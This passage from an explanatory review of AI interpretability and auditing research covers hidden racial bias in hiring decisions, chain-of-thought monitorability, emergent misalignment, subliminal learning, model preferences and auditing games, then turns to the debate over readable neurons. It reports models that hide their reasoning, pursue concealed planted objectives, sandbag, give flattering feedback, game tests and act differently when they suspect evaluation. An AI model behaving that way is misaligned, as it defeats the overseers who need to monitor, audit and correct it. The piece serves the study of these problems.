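2. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents race. They found one for sex in the same way.
3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction and left everything else alone.

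If the two groups average 3 and 1 along the race direction, the midpoint is 2. Résumés that would have measured 3.4 and 0.8 both become 2, so later layers can't use that measurement to tell them apart.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Mistral Small 24B's score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 points, though Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. This is strong evidence that the models' representation of race produced much of the gap, although the models didn't mention race in their stated reasons.

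Making this edit still requires someone to suspect race first and to have access to the model's activations, which the commercial models do not offer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) addresses the first problem by screening for many possible influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It reports an influence only if changing it shifts decisions by more than chance would, after correction for the number of tests, and the chain of thought does not mention it. A lender could use this method to look for a hidden postcode penalty without suspecting postcode in advance, provided that postcode was among the influences screened.

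### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even an incomplete chain of thought can let people catch misbehaviour they would otherwise miss.

One reason a chain of thought can reveal a model's plans is that the model has to write down some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers before writing each token. A model can therefore carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to write something, and longer calculations must use the text as working memory. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, some of the reasoning must appear in the chain of thought.

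The other is propensity, meaning that models often write down their reasons even when they don't need to, in phrases such as "Let's hack". This habit is useful but less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model any less capable.

This distinction helps reconcile the hiring results with the Hugging Face transcripts. Choosing whom to interview takes little reasoning, so race can affect the choice without appearing in the text. Karvonen and Marks make a similar suggestion. An attack that takes days of planning is much harder to carry out without writing down any of the plan. But even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text is only guaranteed to contain some of the information it used. The model could write an innocent-looking plan and do the incriminating part in its activations, or use words in a way that people cannot decode. Some serious harms,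 such as deleting a hospital's records with a single command, may also need very little reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that this opportunity may not last. A model's written reasoning could drift away from readable English if training rewards only correct answers. Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable could teach the model to hide any that doesn't. New model designs might also reason without text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking legibility and coverage so that developers can notice if either gets worse.

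*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes models as already getting worse at narrating their reasoning. The hint tests don't show a simple decline, since the highest-scoring model in Young's study was released in December 2025, almost a year after DeepSeek-R1.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the hint experiments, the researchers chose the influence, but training can also give a model values that nobody intended. Jan Betley and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

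*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material. The model's rate of misaligned answers on the paper's tests rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

As with the lender's networks A and B, the financial examples fit both a model that gives reckless advice only about money and one that gives it about everything. A developer who tested only financial questions could not tell which model the training had produced.

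The effect also varies with the training material. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. According to the paper, the cause is still contested, partly because researchers have tested competing explanations on different models and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this result holds up, developers might get some warning of misalignment before fine-tuning, even without a full explanation of its cause.

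In emergent misalignment, a reviewer could at least see that the training examples were bad. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, removes even that clue. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
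2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal, even though a person checking the training data would have seen only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model.

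Nief and colleagues found that the transfer is real but fragile. It depends on LoRA, a way to fine-tune with less computation by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights, a rank-8 LoRA correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The transfer was weak when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

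It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what it is. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves after it was fine-tuned at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. Before fine-tuning, the share was 8.9%.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
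| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The model fine-tuned as "ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under the ChatGPT prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. An auditor who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the training had not passed anything on.

These results make it less likely that values spread unnoticed through subliminal learning in ordinary training. They don't show whether the GPT results have the same explanation, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The researchers also knew which preference to look for because they had planted it, whereas a developer who trains on another model's output would not know which trait to test for.

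### Preferences that depend on the question

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences that nobody specified. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only A or B. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first.

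They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices on new pairs, the more consistent the preferences are. Predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

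Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by modelling the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b. For example, if a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first equal one in the second. The researchers note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright, so asking a model about its values could miss this one.

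Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the question format helped to produce this result. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not exactly repeat the earlier experiment, but their findings cast serious doubt on the claim that GPT-4o has deeply ingrained views about whose lives matter more.

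The problem extends beyond one model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so for 48.2% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. Khan and colleagues found that superficial changes, such as reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

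Consistency under forced choice seems robust. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. But the paper also found a gap between these preferences and what the models did. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies in which stated and revealed preferences diverged.

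The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may be indifferent between two options and still break ties in a regular way when it has to choose. That could matter if an agent had to divide scarce medicine between two hospitals, since its tie-breaking rule would then determine who got it. Survey answers are weak evidence of whether this would happen, so researchers would have to test the agent on the task itself, at least in simulation.

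### Searching for a planted objective

People who audit a model usually don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues recreated this situation in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a model to get high scores from its reward model, the automated scorer that rates answers during training, even where the scorer was wrong. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

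*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) notes that teams found the objective by inspecting features inside the network, among other methods. Four teams are too few to show how much this helped, especially since those that could look inside the network could also search the training data, which a real model's developer might keep secret.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) ran a similar game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given a password, which showed that it was hiding an ability. The organisers could also include harmless models, so that auditors who suspected every model would do badly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that prompting alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

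Games with human teams are expensive, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

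| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Editing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour except when the model had to generate its user's messages. In those messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how it treated staff from different companies. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

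The three best tools do not look inside the network. This seems to conflict with the 2025 game, possibly because the agent often failed to use what the internal tools found. In one case, the planted behaviour was to write programs that simply returned the expected test answers. The internal tools picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. The results also overstate the agent's ability, because it had ten guesses and the test included no harmless models that it could have wrongly accused.

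### From planted values to deployed models

Most of the hint and hiring experiments used released models without retraining them, so the main uncertainty about those results is whether the test prompts resemble real users' requests. In the experiments that planted values in a model, it is also uncertain whether a developer would build a similar model by accident.

Planted values may be unusually easy to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. A value that develops gradually over months of training, or the habits that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, could be spread much more widely.

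The training method also greatly affects how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against disclosure, but 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. For the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* likewise found that an interpretability method's performance varied enormously with how researchers trained the model. Developers therefore can't use the success rate on one set of models with planted behaviours to determine how likely an audit is to find a hidden value in their own product.

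*How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to make planted models more realistic and finds that its measures of realism correlate with how easy the models are to audit. It does not show that realism causes the difference, and it warns that researchers could end up training models to score well on the measures without making them more realistic.

Developers also audit their actual products before release, often with automated tools that invent a scenario and simulate its results. But models sometimes write that the scenario looks like a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had a model repeatedly criticise and revise the scenarios. This made them more realistic and reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that they looked like tests. Even so, a model that writes this less often may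 still be responding to signs of a test, just as the models in the hint experiments used hints that they didn't mention.

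## Attempts to read networks and to build readable ones

A model's answers and written reasoning may not reveal its values, but those values still have to be somewhere in the network. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. If it succeeded, an auditor could find the lender's postcode penalty without guessing which applicant to test. Other researchers would rather build models that people can read from the start, though this may limit what the models can do.

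### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The two units in the lender's network are neurons, and the function of each can be described in a sentence. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a large network. Olah's team studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, partly by collecting the images that made each neuron fire most strongly. Some neurons clearly detected curves. But *Zoom In* (2020) also showed a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

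Some neurons respond to both cars and cats, so an engineer tracing how the network recognises cars can't tell which of the two a signal from such a neuron means. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes these polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, instead of its own neuron.

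Suppose a network has two neurons and has to record whether a text mentions a dog, an invoice or a violin. It can give the three features directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for invoice and (−0.5, −0.87) for violin. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the two products. When a feature is present, it interferes with the readings of the other two by adding cos 120° = −0.5 to each.

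| Features in the text | Neuron values | Dog reading | Invoice reading | Violin reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog and invoice | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces negative readings with zero, it perfectly recovers any feature that appears alone. When two features appear together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 texts in 10,000. The network has therefore gained a third feature with little error, but anyone who inspects the first neuron alone will see it respond to dogs, invoices and violins.

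*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a plain-language account from 2023, describes a version with five concepts in two neurons. If the five are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and interfere by about +0.31. Setting negative readings to zero does not remove this positive interference, so the network must also ignore weak readings. The problem is easier to manage in large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to each other.

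A mixed neuron is not proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways one can arise. The simplest is a rotation. If a network stores two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as directions, the reader has to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do this:

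1. It takes the activations x from one layer of the model.
2. It converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f1, f2 and so on, none of them negative.
3. It multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f1 + f2 + …), so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping most strengths at zero.

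In the two-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would recover separate features for dogs, invoices and violins. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied an autoencoder to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When researchers artificially increased the activation of the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected its behaviour. In InceptionV1, autoencoders also recovered detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover.

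However, the training formula rewards short descriptions, even when the network uses longer ones. In the second row of the table, the autoencoder could describe the activations as dog and invoice, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the point (0.5, 0.87) is at distance 1 from zero, so a single "dog and invoice" feature could reconstruct it for a penalty of λ. If such texts are common and the autoencoder has an unused feature, training will favour this invented feature even though the network has only three.

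In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines also beat autoencoders at steering language models. Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that the resulting features often scored about as well as meaningful ones on common quality measures.

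These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect something already known, but weaker evidence against using them to discover something unexpected, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. Work on autoencoders has continued, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts recent ones for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

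On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, then working at the startup Goodfire, wrote that most neurons are readable without being untangled first.

He went back to the images that most excited the cat-and-car neuron and looked for one thing they might have in common. Within seconds he saw a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The V shape therefore fits the neuron's response to other images too, which a label invented just to cover cats and cars might not. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose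 shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector feeding into a set of dog neurons, and proposed that the network was storing "car" there for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the pattern.

His alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Another neuron fired on "pr", some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

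The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were readable. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the new last layer easily readable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as superposition would predict. This tests the rival explanations, although it covers one family of image models and relies on his own judgement of readability.

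Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The clarification matters for auditing. If a neuron in a lender's network fires both for people in district 0.9 and for people who have just moved house, an auditor could record its single function as detecting "unsettled applicants", and that label would hide the postcode penalty.

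### How the audits counted "one main job"

Cammarata had begun an automated project at OpenAI to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023, the project found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most lenient measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model, a neuron can take positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

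With a random sample of 500, chance would rarely move a figure of 70% by more than four points. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one job. Cammarata says in a footnote that the share depends on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks, how deep in the network the neuron is, and what the auditor counts as one thing. For example, one neuron's strong activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones also concern other voyages and steam engines. An auditor could count these as one job with offshoots or as several related jobs.

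Audit errors can also make neurons look messier than they are. The audit tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were relatively small. He calls the audits preliminary and included an overall figure only because early reviewers felt lost without one.

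The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the models and the questions differ. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then predicted the neuron's activations from it. A neuron with a single function could still fail that test if the explanation was poor. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL come from different tools and measure different things.

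Researchers can also describe much the same behaviour as a mixture of concepts. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) assumes that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept, and divides the texts that activate each neuron into groups. On three open models, explanations based on these groups matched the neurons' activations better than single explanations did. Cammarata would treat some of the groups as branches of one concept.

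### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

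Nanda also worries that labeling neurons one at a time misses what they do together. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most pairs surely do nothing interesting together, but the labels of single neurons don't show which pairs matter.

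Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. An engineer could know what every unit in a lender's network detects and still not know how the units combine to refuse an applicant. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate so precise a figure, so Hilton's number is best read as an expert's estimate that most of the work remains.

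Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier, although he had written in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that interpretability's success stories were multiplying fast. Calling it a hunch seems fair for the essay's broadest claim, that studying neurons directly may be most of what interpretability needs, which Cammarata himself labels highly speculative. It is too harsh for the retrained InceptionV1, which other researchers can inspect.

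*The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the essay but warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but draw the wrong conclusions from them. It also notes that Olah once suggested that much of a network might be "dark matter" that nobody can observe.

Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, would benefit if he were right. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the company's business as developing ways to steer the training of models, and investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest is a reason to give more weight to tests by people outside the company, who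 can run them because anyone can download the Qwen models.

### The technical paper and the first outside tests

Goodfire published the essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. Its main results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Cammarata had written that the companion would say more about models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, which are much larger than the Qwen model.

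The paper claims that few neurons matter at any moment. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. The paper also claims that most neurons have a single or dominant role, judged by which other parts of the network drive them and use their output. Finally, it claims that an AI agent can write a short description of a neuron that predicts its behaviour. With the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

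This answers part of Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because a vague description should predict badly. But random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and a description is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the description would flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. If someone used it to monitor a deployed model, about 98% of the alarms would be false.

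A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic. One that responds mainly to Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. An average such as the 2.9% rise in loss can easily miss these rare roles, which may be the ones an investigator cares about.

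On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reported a test of the first claim on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which agrees with Goodfire. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose as the models grew.

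| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The same study found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the neurons in a shared expert that is always active. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12% if all of them are ranked together. Having more neurons makes an explanation of any single output longer, though it doesn't make each neuron harder to read. The researchers have announced a second study to test the 90% figure.

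*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports the essay's general direction. It examines both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Without looking at the output, this pairing would seem arbitrary. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

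In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for safety work. Neurons they selected by function generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including cases of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it, which an audit of the model's answers could easily miss.

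Those behaviours were planted, so the difficulties with such tests apply here too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also notes that an original aim of the field was to predict harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

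Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) studied verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. These states are a natural place to look for reasons that a model could have given but left out of its chain of thought. If a model has learned to rely on postcode but cannot put that reliance into words, detecting it would require another method.

### Models that are readable from the start

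In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that for many important decisions, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that a post hoc explanation cannot agree with a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. She also rejected the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

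Her best-known example is a list of rules that a computer found in the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

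The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, though that is a modest standard. Anyone can also see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record. A defence lawyer could explain that to a judge in one sentence. Deciding whether sex should count and choosing to predict arrests are still value judgements.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box from home-loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. On the view that opacity is a choice, a lender that used a 300-unit network on similar data would have little excuse for its model being unreadable.

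Rudin's claim is most convincing for tables of data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of arrests. Even then, a good readable model isn't guaranteed, and finding one can take a lot of computation. Readability alone is also not enough, since Amsterdam could read its welfare model but still failed to predict how it would treat new applicants.

Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin and colleagues built an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training examples. When it labels a bird's species, it can show a similar wing or beak from another photograph as the reason. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. People can follow the last step, from similarities to a label, but an ordinary network still calculates the similarities, and later work showed that the model could rate two patches as similar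 when people saw no resemblance.

The claim is unproven for open-ended language and for agents, and it is unclear what a readable model for either would look like. Developers can still keep some decisions out of the black box. For example, a lender could use a language model to help write a scoring rule, then check the rule and use it without the model. This works for repeated decisions of a known type, but an agent that faces a new situation at every step has no finished rule to follow.

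### Transformers with most connections removed

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small models while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest ones, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. They then removed every part that a particular task did not need.

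One task was to finish a piece of text in the programming language Python with the right quotation mark. If the text opens with a single quote, it has to close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow:

1. An early layer records whether each token is a quotation mark, and whether it is single or double.
2. A later layer looks back past the intervening text to the opening mark.
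3. It copies the type of that mark to the current position.
4. The model then predicts the matching mark.

The researchers checked this account by deleting the rest of the model, which left the behaviour intact, and by deleting these few connections, which destroyed it. Across several simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

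Sparse models take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models gave a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The tasks, such as choosing a quotation mark, also had a known right method. The circuit for deciding whether to attack another company's computers may not have such a tidy form.

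### Whether the gap is widening

In June 2026, Horvitz and West warned in *Science* that the gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand about them is widening. The work on neurons might seem to refute this, since even a sceptical reading of the audits suggests that far more neurons have recognisable functions than people believed three years earlier.

Researchers can explain a growing share of neurons while the number they can't explain also grows. Going by the figures for Gemma 3, the smallest model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.3 million. Suppose researchers could explain 2% of the neurons in the small model and, with better tools, 70% of those in the large one. About 36,000 neurons would be unexplained in the small model and 400,000 in the large one, an 11-fold increase despite a 35-fold rise in the share explained.

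Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to understand eventually. He argues that their neurons respond to a narrower range of things, which makes them easier to recognise, and that each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword. Researchers can also use AI agents to test explanations, so their ability to read networks may grow with the networks' abilities. That would slow the widening of the gap between the two, and might even narrow it, but people would then be relying on one opaque system to describe another, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

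For the largest models, the evidence so far favours Horvitz and West. Goodfire's detailed tests cover a mid-sized open model, OpenAI's readable circuits come from tiny models, and outsiders can't inspect the neurons of the leading commercial systems. A lender working from a table of incomes and postcodes may be able to avoid the gap by using a readable model. The hardest cases are those in which an employer or hospital uses a language model for a decision that a simpler model might have handled, and nobody has compared the two.

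## Experiments and surveys with people

A lender could switch to a readable model, or attach a faithful explanation to every refusal, and still make the same mistakes if its loan officers accept whatever the system recommends. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. If a system makes 20 wrong recommendations and an officer accepts 15 of them, her overreliance is 75%. To test whether explanations reduce overreliance, researchers deliberately give people some wrong advice and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't.

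### Seeing how a simple model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see a model's workings notice more of its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw the weights, some saw only the predicted price, and some worked without a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

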